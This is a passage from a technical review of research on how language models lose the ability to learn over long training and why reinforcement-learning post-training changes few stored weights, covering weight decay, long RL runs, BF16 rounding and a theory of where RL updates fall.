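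This agreement is weak support for the law, because both sizes lie far outside the range of the data. The larger is 22 times the size of the biggest model tested. Even within that range, the law can be far off. It gives 32 tasks for the 53M model, which began to decline after 54, and 138 for the 314M model, which began to decline after 118.

Other curves fit the same eight points almost as well but give very different answers for large models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tried several, and their coefficients lead to these predictions:

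| Relation between onset and model size | Error on the eight models (tasks) | Error when predicting a left-out model (tasks) | Onset at 1 billion weights | Onset at 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 11.5 | 17.9 | 1.8 trillion tokens | 9.0 trillion tokens |
| Straight line | 11.8 | 31.1 | 1.9 trillion tokens | 12.6 trillion tokens |
| Logarithm | 14.9 | 24.6 | 0.6 trillion tokens | 0.9 trillion tokens |

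The power law is the best of these at predicting a left-out model, which is a fair reason to prefer it. But larger models bring diminishing returns only if the exponent is below 1. The estimated exponent is only 1.7 standard errors below 1 (the standard error is 0.10), and eight models are too few to rule out an exponent of 1, which would mean that the onset grows in proportion to size.

### Signs inside the network

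If an internal measurement tracked the loss of learning ability, developers could identify an affected checkpoint without training it on anything new. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for such a measurement in the average size of the weights, in dormant units and in attention heads.

They counted a unit as dormant if its average output was at most 1% of the average for its layer. An attention head combines information from earlier tokens, giving each token a weight. The more evenly the head spreads its attention across tokens, the higher the entropy of these weights. They called a head "lazy" if its entropy was above 90% of the maximum and "collapsed" if it was below 10%.

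| Sign | Where it fits the decline | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Larger weights | Weights grew over time in most models | In the 106M model, weights shrank from cycle 8 to cycle 20 while learning got worse. In the 53M model, they grew over the first seven cycles while learning improved |
| Dormant units | They increased in the 53M and 106M models | They did not increase in the 12M model after cycle 5, although its learning kept getting worse |
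| Collapsed heads | They increased in the 53M model | They decreased in the 106M model |
| Lazy heads | They increased before the decline in the 106M model | They increased only after the decline had begun in the 12M model |

More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53M model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106M model. This probably affects learning, but none of the signs reliably shows when learning starts to decline or how bad the decline is. The evidence is also correlational, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not revive the dormant units to see whether learning recovered.

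### Stronger weight decay in pretraining

Weight decay acts directly on one of the suspected causes, large weights. At each step, AdamW first moves a weight θ according to its gradient and then shrinks it slightly:

θ ← θ − γλθ

where γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0004 and the common setting λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.004% of the weight. With λ = 1, it removes 0.04%.

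Han and colleagues pretrained models with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Six required written-out reasoning, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one was about safety. The table shows which values of λ they found gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
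|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Low pretraining loss and good results after fine-tuning conflict most clearly in the last model. Its pretraining loss was 2.609 with the usual weight decay of λ = 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but both higher settings gave better results after fine-tuning. The three versions scored 61%, 60% and 56% on general tests before fine-tuning, yet the version with λ = 1.0 ended up better at the reasoning tasks than the one with λ = 0.1.

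Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay in pretraining still helped when they changed the pretraining learning rate or the fine-tuning learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The runs they compared differed only in λ, so the stronger decay caused the benefit, but how it did so is less clear.

The models may have had more useful internal signals to build on. With stronger decay, a simple linear classifier could more accurately identify a text's topic or sentiment from those signals. Fine-tuning might then have started from a better place even if the network learned no faster. Han and colleagues measured final performance but not learning speed, so their results don't show whether this happened.

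They also don't show that weight decay prevents the decline that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found. Even at 140 tokens per weight, the OLMo-2 model was far below the 1,900 or more at which that decline began. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used λ = 0.1 throughout, so whether stronger decay would have delayed the decline is still untested.

### From pretraining to post-training

Post-training uses far less data than these experiments did. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the longer published RL runs, in which a model with 1.5 billion weights was trained for 4,380 steps. The paper's estimate of about 140 billion tokens assumes that every answer reached the 16,000-token limit. Most answers were 4,000 to 5,000 tokens long, so the true total was probably nearer 40 billion. That is equivalent to about eight of the 5-billion-token language tasks, while the power law predicts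 that a model of this size would start losing its ability to learn after about 500 such tasks.

The learning rate was also 0.000001, at most a thousandth of the rate in the language experiment. A post-training run of this kind is therefore unlikely to cause the loss of learning ability that many cycles of pretraining caused.

But post-training starts from weights that have already been pretrained. If the power law held for eight billion weights, the decline would begin at about 10 trillion tokens, and Llama-3-8B was pretrained on 15 trillion. Such a model's ability to learn might already be declining when post-training begins. This may not matter much in practice, because the onset is only the point where learning stops improving, and the changes around it in the small models were around 1%.

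Heavy SFT may be a more serious problem for later RL. Liu and colleagues, who compared 2 and 32 passes of SFT on the same mathematics examples, found that RL then raised the average score on eight tests by 7.9 points in the first case and 4.9 in the second. They could largely repair the heavily trained model by averaging its weights with those of the base model:

θ = ½ θ(after SFT) + ½ θ(base)

After RL, the averaged model scored 17.0, matching the lightly trained model, while the unrepaired model scored 14.9. The averaged model's score rose to 17.5 when the small set of units that contributed most to overconfident predictions were also restored to their base values.

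This shows that the damage was reversible, but it doesn't identify the cause. Averaging undoes half of SFT's change to the weights, which reduces their growth and also makes the model's answers more varied, and either effect could help RL. The result is also less clear in Qwen3-8B, a larger model trained to handle customer-service requests. Too much SFT lowered its score after RL from 78.3 to 70.3 on retail requests but raised it from 16.1 to 19.9 on airline requests.

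RL can also fail when the network's ability to learn is intact. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares RL from a base model with RL from two fine-tuned versions, one that already showed the target behaviour fairly often and one that almost never did. With Qwen2-7B, the base model and the first version learned the behaviour almost perfectly, while the second failed completely. RL strengthens answers that the model produces, so it can't strengthen the right kind of answer if the model never produces one.

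A model's score after SFT doesn't show how it will respond to more training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines models that differed in late pretraining but had similar refusal rates, general ability and instruction following after the same safety training. Further post-training then weakened their refusals to different degrees. This shows that checkpoints can differ in ways ordinary tests miss, but it isn't evidence of plasticity loss, because it concerns how well models keep an old behaviour. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats SFT as preparation for RL rather than an end in itself.

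### Long reinforcement-learning runs

If post-training quickly used up a model's ability to learn, long reinforcement learning (RL) runs should stall and stay stalled. Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged RL) project is a useful test because its runs stalled several times. In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), the team trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following.

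The team trained the model in eight consecutive runs. Towards the end of the first, its scores became unstable, and when they extended that run, its results on programming problems fell sharply. They responded with what they call a hard reset, which cleared the optimiser's running averages and replaced the fixed reference copy of the model used in training with a recent one. The training method penalised the KL divergence between the model and this reference. As the model moved away from the reference, the penalty could outweigh the reward and hold back further changes.

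After the reset, training continued with the same settings and the scores rose again. The reset did not change the model's own weights, unlike the resets that Dohare and colleagues used to restore plasticity. So the model could still learn from those weights, and the penalty, the stale optimiser averages or both must have stalled its progress.

Later resets are harder to interpret because the team often changed something else at the same time, such as the training data, the reward or the number of answers per problem. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the logic-puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format, and the model made little progress on some harder kinds of puzzle.

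A later version of this model stalled again after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued its training with either 16 answers per problem, the usual number, or 512. With 16, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.1, then fell to 62.0 after 134 hours. With 512, it reached 62.6 after 98 hours and 63.0 after 174 hours.

A simple calculation shows why more answers might help. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in N attempts is

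1 − 0.99^N

If a model solves a problem on about 1% of attempts, its chance of getting at least one correct answer is 15% with 16 attempts and 99% with 512. With 16 attempts, most such problems would therefore produce only wrong answers and give RL nothing to reinforce. Liu, Lu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration rather than a basic limit of RL.

However, the improvement was only 0.33 percentage points on more than 10,000 test problems when both methods had trained for the same time. The experiment also used a higher learning rate to suit the larger batches. Bigger steps can partly offset lost plasticity, so the result favours exploration as the explanation without ruling out plasticity loss.

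Interference between problems is another possible reason for a plateau. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that RL can reduce the number of problems a model can solve, because training reinforces the problems it already solves and makes it worse at others. This effect is closer to forgetting than to plasticity loss.

He et al. trained two models without resets or a KL penalty, keeping the same settings throughout. One model's average on nine mathematics tests rose from 37.7% to 54.9% over 4,380 steps, and the other's rose from 56.7% to 64.3% over 3,440 steps. Long runs therefore do not always need resets, at least for models of this size and on mathematics.

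They also produced plateaus by accident when they tried to improve the method. Starting from the same weights as the first model, they added a penalty for very long answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, levelled off at 50% instead of reaching 55%. When they also used a more lenient program to check the answers, it levelled off at 45%. In both cases, the entropy of the model's answers fell to less than half its usual level. Since the starting weights were identical, earlier training cannot explain the difference.

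More recent runs show that larger models can also keep learning. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), models learned to write programs and prove them correct. The strongest runs, including two with a 35-billion-parameter model, were still improving when the training budget ran out. On one task, the share of solutions that passed the proof checker rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, helped by a reward that gave partial credit for incomplete proofs.

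Steady progress on one kind of problem shows that a model can still learn, but not that it learns as well as it did at the start. None of these long runs included a test on unfamiliar material, like the Vietnamese test, that could show whether its learning ability had declined.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) comes closer, using models that control a robot from images and instructions. After RL on one task after another, the models could still learn new tasks well, even with LoRA limiting the rank of the updates. The paper's explanation is that RL gives the network little to learn, because with a simple success-or-failure reward, each attempt provides roughly one piece of information, however long it lasts, whereas an SFT example provides some with every token.

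## Reinforcement learning that changes a small share of the weights

If reinforcement learning (RL) gives a network little to learn, it may also leave most of its weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after RL or preference training. In nearly all of them, training had changed fewer than a third of the weights, even though every weight was free to change.

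### Models before and after training

The table shows the share of weights that training left unchanged, called update sparsity, for ten models. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵, and a stricter tolerance lowers some of their figures considerably.

| Model | Method | Trains on the model's own answers? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GRPO | Yes | 68.5% |
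| Eurus-2-7B | PRIME | Yes | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | PPO | Yes | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Yes | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | ORPO | No | 76.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | KTO | No | 81.2% |
| Tulu-3-8B | DPO | No | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | No | 86.5% |
| Tulu-3-70B | DPO | No | 95.2% |
| Eurus-7B | KTO | No | 96.0% |

GRPO, PRIME and PPO are RL methods in the sense used here. The other four are preference methods, and the two highest figures come from them. The range of 68.5% to 96.0% leaves out a second ORPO model in the paper's appendix, which had only 53.2% of its weights unchanged.

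SFT left far fewer weights unchanged by the same measurement, only 6% to 15% in three models. The developers also chose different data and settings for the two stages, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

In the most striking case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without any SFT, for more than 8,000 steps. The sparsity therefore can't depend on earlier SFT, and it isn't limited to short runs.

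After a sparse update, the unchanged weights keep their old values and are still used in every calculation, so the model itself does not become sparse. A small share of a large model is still a lot of weights. DPO changed 4.8% of the weights in Tulu-3-70B, or about 3.4 billion.

### Where the changes fall

Mukherjee and colleagues examined a DPO model and a PRIME model layer by layer and found a similar share of changed weights in nearly every matrix, so the changes were not concentrated in a few layers. The exceptions were the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most RL changes fall in the intermediate layers, so the pattern may be less even in other models.

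The updates were also nearly full rank, averaging between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum rank in the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested. We would expect this from scattered changes, because a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can reach full rank with only 4,096 non-zero entries, one in each row and column. If training changes 20% of the entries, the update has about 3.4 million non-zero entries. The sparsity of the updates is therefore no evidence that RL makes low-rank updates of the kind that LoRA imposes.

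However, rank counts directions regardless of their strength. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the RL update of each matrix into its singular patterns and kept only the strongest. They scaled this rank-1 update up to the size of the original and added it to the base model. The resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The same procedure worked much less well for SFT.

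That percentage compares total accuracy, so it can overstate how much of the improvement survives. Suppose RL raises a model's score from 70 to 80 and the rank-1 version scores 79.2. It has 99% of the full model's accuracy but only 92% of its gain. Even so, one direction in each matrix can produce most of the gain when the update is full rank by a simple count.

### Retraining only the changed weights

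If the unchanged weights play no part in RL, freezing them should make little difference. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with DPO and PRIME in four steps:

1. Train all the weights as usual.
2. Compare the result with the starting weights and make a mask, which has a 1 for every weight that changed and a 0 for every other weight.
3. Return to the starting weights and repeat the training with the same data, settings and number of steps, but multiply the gradient by the mask before each step. Only the weights in the "subnetwork" marked with a 1 can now change.
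4. Compare the two trained models.

| | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that match in the two trained models | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Score after training all weights | 40.3 | 69.8 |
| Score after training the subnetwork | 41.9 | 72.2 |

The DPO scores are averages over five tests of reasoning and knowledge. The PRIME scores come from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where the 2.4-point difference is 12 problems. A gap of that size could be due to chance, so the result supports the claim that the subnetwork matched the full model, but not that it did better.

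The agreement between the weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because the frozen weights match by construction. The mask froze weights that had ended the first run close to their starting values, and the second run kept them at those starting values. If the PRIME mask froze 77% of the weights, the share that stayed unchanged in the published PRIME model, then the 23% that were free to move consisted of 13.5 percentage points that matched and 9.5 that did not. The two runs would then agree on about 59% of the weights they both trained.

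All the weights matched when the tolerance was raised from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. But the learning rate in these experiments peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the usual optimisers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 10⁻⁴. Many weights in the starting model might also pass this looser test, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how many do.

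The experiment also requires a full training run to find the mask. It shows that RL could have worked without updating the other weights, but it doesn't give developers a way to pick the useful weights before training.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, chose their masks before training, without a trial run. They defined a matrix's "principal" weights as the largest entries that remain after reducing it to its strongest singular components. Training only these weights gave the worst results of any mask they tried. A mask that favoured non-principal weights and those with small values closely followed ordinary RL, but it trained about 70% of the weights, a much larger share than the subnetworks in the earlier experiment.

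### Overlap between runs

If RL updated a fixed subnetwork, the same weights would change in every run from the same starting model. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues took the weights that changed in one run and calculated what share of them also changed in another. If the second run changed weights at random, the expected overlap would equal the share of all weights that it changed.

| What differed between the runs | Changed weights in run 1 that also changed in run 2 (chance) | Changed weights in run 2 that also changed in run 1 (chance) |
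|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and method | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The random seed controls chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. When two runs differed only in the seed, the sets of weights they changed overlapped much more than expected by chance, but about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other. The starting model influences which weights change but does not fully determine them.

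Overlap also doesn't measure whether two runs change a weight in the same way, since one might raise it and the other lower it. *Sparsity Curse* compared the updates of separate RL models layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal, so knowing the direction of one update barely helps predict the direction of another.

### Why so many weights stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues found that a KL penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step, had little effect on how sparse the updates were, although both seem likely to make them sparser. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unchanged with both and 68.8% without them.

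Over 21 checkpoints of a PRIME run, longer training changed more weights, but sparsity levelled off at around 80%. About 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and later returned to their original values, and 20% ended at a new value.

Mukherjee and colleagues identify training on "in-distribution" data, which resembles what the model would write itself, as a main cause of RL changing so few weights. On-policy RL uses such data automatically. For methods that train on fixed answers, developers can bring the data closer to what the model would write by first running SFT on it.

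| Training | In-distribution? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, with new answers sampled in each round | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT (Tulu-3-8B) | Yes | 81.4% |
| Ordinary SFT (Llama-3.1-8B) | No | 6.8% |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers (Zephyr-7B) | No | About 7% |

Both single-round SFT runs trained the model to imitate example answers with the same loss, but one update was sparse and the other dense. RL therefore isn't necessary for a sparse update, and a preference method doesn't guarantee one, since the DPO update was dense.

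The proposed reason is that a model needs little adjustment to produce an answer to which it already assigns a high probability. For a token with probability p, the gradient of −log p with respect to that token's raw score is −(1 − p). The magnitude of this gradient is 0.05 when p is 0.95, and 19 times as large (0.95) when p is 0.05.

This can only be part of the explanation. AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so smaller gradients do not necessarily produce smaller steps.

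Whether successive steps point in the same direction may matter more. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The agreement was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They used this result to question the value of averaging gradients in RL, but it could also help explain sparsity. A weight that takes 400 equal steps in one direction moves 400 step lengths, but if each step goes up or down at random, it typically ends about 20 step lengths from where it started.

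The data explanation fits the ORPO model less well. Its developers started from a pretrained model, skipped SFT and used preference data that the model had not generated, yet 76.9% of the weights stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that several factors may interact and that they had to rely partly on public models, whose training they did not control.

The choice of optimiser also greatly affects how many weights change. The 2026 paper compares AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, AdamW left 91.3% of the weights unchanged and had an average score of 69.5, while SGD left 99.99% unchanged and averaged 70.0. SGD needed a much higher learning rate, but it matched AdamW's performance while changing hundreds of times fewer weights. The number of changed weights is therefore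 a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

Mukherjee and colleagues now attribute the sparsity to many very small updates combined with rounding in the number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) likewise reports that about 99% of stored weights stay unchanged after a single RL step, although the gradients are dense.

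### Could the unchanged weights still learn?

A weight can stay the same during reinforcement learning because training didn't need to change it or because it could no longer respond. A network with many inactive units, for example, would have a sparse update because those units' weights receive almost no gradient. Unchanged weights therefore don't show that the network has spare capacity or has kept its plasticity.

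The dense updates are evidence against this as a general explanation. SFT changed about 93% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, so most of them could still change. But a change in a weight doesn't show that the weight can help the network learn.

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) provide better evidence. They chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and trained with RL. They repeated this with 20 different selections on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. With nearly all the selections, the models did at least as well on mathematics problems or a sorting task as models trained with ordinary RL, even though any two selections had almost no weights in common.

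If ordinary RL changes 20% of a model's weights, about 80% of a randomly selected set will be weights it would have left unchanged. Training only a randomly selected set still works, which suggests that these weights can support the same learning when training has to use them. If so, the subnetwork that ordinary RL changes is one of many that would work.

Adewuyi and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold to train only 1% of the weights, and these runs collapsed more often than ordinary RL runs. Performance usually held up when they trained as little as 0.05% of the weights, but it fell sharply at about 0.01%.

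They explain the result by arguing that only a few directions of change have much effect on the model's outputs during RL. If each of these directions involves nearly all the weights a little, training a random selection of weights can have almost the same effect as training all of them. They estimated that about 44 directions mattered in the 0.5-billion-weight model on the sorting task. But performance was already falling sharply with 49,000 trainable weights, about a thousand times the number of directions, so the estimate does not explain how many trainable weights are needed.

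These experiments lasted only 100 to 150 steps and did not compare a model before and after a long RL run, so they don't show whether such a run reduces the learning ability of the weights it leaves unchanged. To test this, researchers could freeze the weights that RL changed and train the others on an unfamiliar task, then train the same set of weights from the checkpoint before RL and compare the results.

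### Sparse updates and forgetting

In their first paper, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve earlier skills better than SFT because it changes fewer weights. They measured the difference in sparsity and tested the models' performance after training, but they took the difference in forgetting from other research. The causal link between sparsity and forgetting is therefore a conjecture.

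The training data could account for both differences. If a model trains on answers to which it already assigns high probability, its behaviour may need to change less. That could preserve its old skills and also leave more weights unchanged, even if the unchanged weights are not what preserves the skills.

The size of the changes is another possible cause. Cai and colleagues found that SFT updates were 10 to 100 times as large as RL updates. A sparser update can be larger than a dense one. For example, an update that moves 10% of the weights by ten units each has more than three times the Euclidean norm of one that moves every weight by one unit.

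Comparing AdamW with SGD could help separate some of these effects, because the two optimisers reached similar scores on the same problems, but SGD changed far fewer weights. If the number of changed weights determines forgetting, the SGD models should have kept much more of their earlier skills. The 2026 paper again suggests that changing fewer weights is linked to less forgetting, but does not test this.

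Adewuyi and colleagues expect RL on a random 1% of the weights to cause more forgetting than ordinary RL, because a random selection will include principal weights that ordinary RL tends to avoid. They left testing this for future work. If they are right, forgetting depends more on which weights change than on how many.

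## How much of the sparsity comes from number precision

A weight that looks unchanged after training may have moved by less than its number format can record. BF16 uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its power of two and seven for its digits. Seven bits can tell 128 values apart, so the format places 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The spacing around a weight w is

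spacing = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It always lies between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's own size, so larger weights sit on a coarser grid.

A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A typical RL step moves it by about 0.000003. Its rounded BF16 value stays the same until the accumulated change reaches half the spacing, 0.00006, which takes about 20 steps in the same direction.

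| Weight | Spacing of BF16 values | Steps of 0.000003 before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | About 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | 1 |

These steps add up only if the software stores them. Most systems keep a 32-bit "master" copy of the weights, apply each step to it, and round only when they make the BF16 copy the model runs on. If the software updates BF16 weights directly, every step too small to change the rounded value is lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with direct BF16 updates needs a higher learning rate to make up for the lost steps.

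The table also shows a problem with the tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used. A weight near 0.001 can move to the next BF16 value, a change of 0.0000076, and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. That change spans more than 100 BF16 values but is still below the tolerance.

### Three new measurements

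Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed just as well as before, but the sparsity was gone.

Miahi and Belilovsky, in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that the sparsity appears after the gradient is computed. They trained five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems for 400 RL steps. At each step, about 99% of the gradient's entries were non-zero, yet about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same.

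A simple estimate comes close to this figure. A step usually has to exceed 1/256 of a weight's size to change its BF16 value, and AdamW's steps are about as large as the learning rate, here 0.000003. Weights larger than 256 × 0.000003, or about 0.00077, should therefore rarely change in a single step. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models were larger than that.

Raising the learning rate makes more weights change, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that RL became unstable above about 0.000005. At the learning rates where RL works well, BF16 rounding therefore erases most weight updates.

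The weights of inactive units receive almost no gradient, so the dense gradients are also evidence that inactive units don't explain why most weights stay the same.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, looked at the same RL updates in several number formats. In a model with 30 billion weights, the share that changed between one version and the next depended almost entirely on the format:

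| Format | Weights changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, ten of them for digits) | 2.43% |
| BF16 (16 bits, seven of them for digits) | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

These figures describe single updates, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after a whole training run. If each step changed a new random 1% of the weights, only about 5% would remain unchanged after 300 steps (0.99³⁰⁰). RL leaves far more unchanged because the same weights keep changing. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update, typically more than 70% of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier update. If the weights were chosen at random, this share would be at most about 6%.

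For whole runs, Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

|new − old| ≤ 0.001 × max(|new|, |old|)

Any two distinct BF16 values differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so only identical values pass this test. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in the models examined, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%.

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
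|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL, after the SFT above | 69.5% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RL | 68.3% |
| NV-ProRL-v2 (1.5 billion weights) | Long RL run | 36.3% |
| UloRL-A3B (30 billion weights) | RL | 91.7% |

The two UniReason models make the fairest comparison because they started from the same pretrained model, were both trained on mathematics, and ended up about equally good at it. The two lowest RL figures come from Nvidia's ProRL project, whose unusually long runs gave more weights time to reach the next BF16 value.

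The correction doesn't explain every difference between studies. *Sparsity Curse* used the old tolerance on two of the same RL models and reported 77.4% and 70.3% of weights unchanged, compared with 53.8% and 45.5% in the corrected test. But with BF16 weights, the tolerance can hide changes only in weights smaller than about 0.002. In a closely related model, Miahi and Belilovsky found only 5% of weights below 0.0016. That is too few to explain the gap of about 24 percentage points, so the two papers probably also differed in which matrices or files they compared.

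*Sparsity Curse* also lists exceptions to the contrast between SFT and RL. One SFT model kept 60% of its weights unchanged, and one RL model kept only 47% unchanged.

### Hidden changes can affect behaviour

Changes that are individually too small for BF16 to record can matter a great deal together, as Gao and Gao (2026) show in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*. In most RL systems, the 32-bit master weights receive the updates, while a separate BF16 copy generates the answers used for training. With a 1.7-billion-weight model and a learning rate of 0.000001, the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights.

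After a single training step, accuracy on 64 logic puzzles rose from 17% to 84% when the model ran on the 32-bit weights. The BF16 copy, tested on the same puzzles, was still at 19% after three steps. A jump that large after one step may come from something simple, such as finishing answers in the expected format, but almost none of the weight change that caused it appeared in the BF16 copy.

Gao and Gao then changed the rounding so that each weight goes at random to one of the two neighbouring BF16 values, rather than always to the nearest, with probabilities that make the average correct. A weight a quarter of the way from one value to the next moves up 25% of the time. They also computed the training loss on the same rounded copy that generated the answers. Across 25 matched pairs of runs, this method was ahead in 18, level in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 percentage points.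 Rounding therefore affected how well these models learned, as well as how sparse their updates looked. Shenfeld and colleagues did not see rounding harm learning, so the harm probably depends on the task and the training set-up.

Mukherjee and colleagues matched AdamW's performance with plain SGD while changing far fewer stored weights, so a model does not always need many visible changes. They attribute the difference in sparsity to AdamW's separate scaling of each weight's step, which enlarges steps where past gradients were small. SGD's updates remained highly sparse when momentum was added, while RMSProp, which also scales steps separately, gave much denser updates.

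### Zhu and colleagues' three-part theory

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes RL updates look sparse. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough for updates previously lost to rounding to register. But they argue that rounding can't be the only cause, because the RL software they used keeps the optimiser's running averages and the summed gradients in 32-bit numbers. They think the sparsity reflects a real bias in where RL changes a model, and they explain that bias in three parts, which they call gates.

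The first gate limits how much the model's outputs can change in one step. RL trains on the model's own answers, so each step moves the model toward a reweighted version of its current output distribution. Zhu and colleagues prove that for a small enough step, the KL divergence between the new and old models is at most about the divergence between that reweighted distribution and the old model. Many RL methods also clip the change in each token's probability, which has a similar effect.

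A limit on output change becomes a limit on weight change. For a small update Δ, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly the outputs respond to each direction of weight change. Suppose that the divergence is at most K and that the response is at least μ in every direction the update uses. Then

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

apart from a correction that vanishes as K shrinks. With K = 0.0002 and μ = 4, the update can be at most 0.01 long. If μ is only 0.04, it can be 0.1 long. A direction to which the outputs respond a hundred times less strongly allows a step ten times as long.

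The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained weights, meaning which directions have strong effects and which have weak ones. A weight matrix is made up of patterns that each map one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output. The principal directions belong to the strongest patterns, which have the largest singular values. They carry the largest signals through the layer, so changing them tends to disturb the model most. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL drifts towards weaker directions because its output change is limited, while SFT changes the principal ones because it trains towards an outside target.

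They support this with two standard results about matrices. An update of size s, meaning its largest singular value, can't change any singular value of the original matrix by more than s. It also can't rotate the top k directions by more than an angle θ, where

sin θ ≤ s / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

and σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are the singular values on either side of the cut. If the gap between them is 0.5 and the update has size 0.05, the rotation is at most about 6 degrees.

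The third gate is BF16 rounding, which hides the small changes that remain in the places RL tends to avoid.

Zhu and colleagues' bounds on singular values and rotation hold for any small update, including one from SFT, so they don't show that RL steers away from principal directions. The case for steering therefore depends on their experiments. The bounds also describe only one step, and thousands of small steps can add up to a large change. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence kept rising throughout training.

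### Rotating the weights and restricting training

Zhu and colleagues first compared trained models with their starting points. RL left the singular values of the weight matrices almost the same and barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT changed both considerably more. They saw the same stability in models trained with RL to use tools or search the web, and in models trained with the preference methods DPO and SimPO. But SFT updates are usually much larger than RL updates, and a larger update normally rotates the principal directions more. Separating the effect of an update's direction from that of its size would require first scaling the two updates to the same length.

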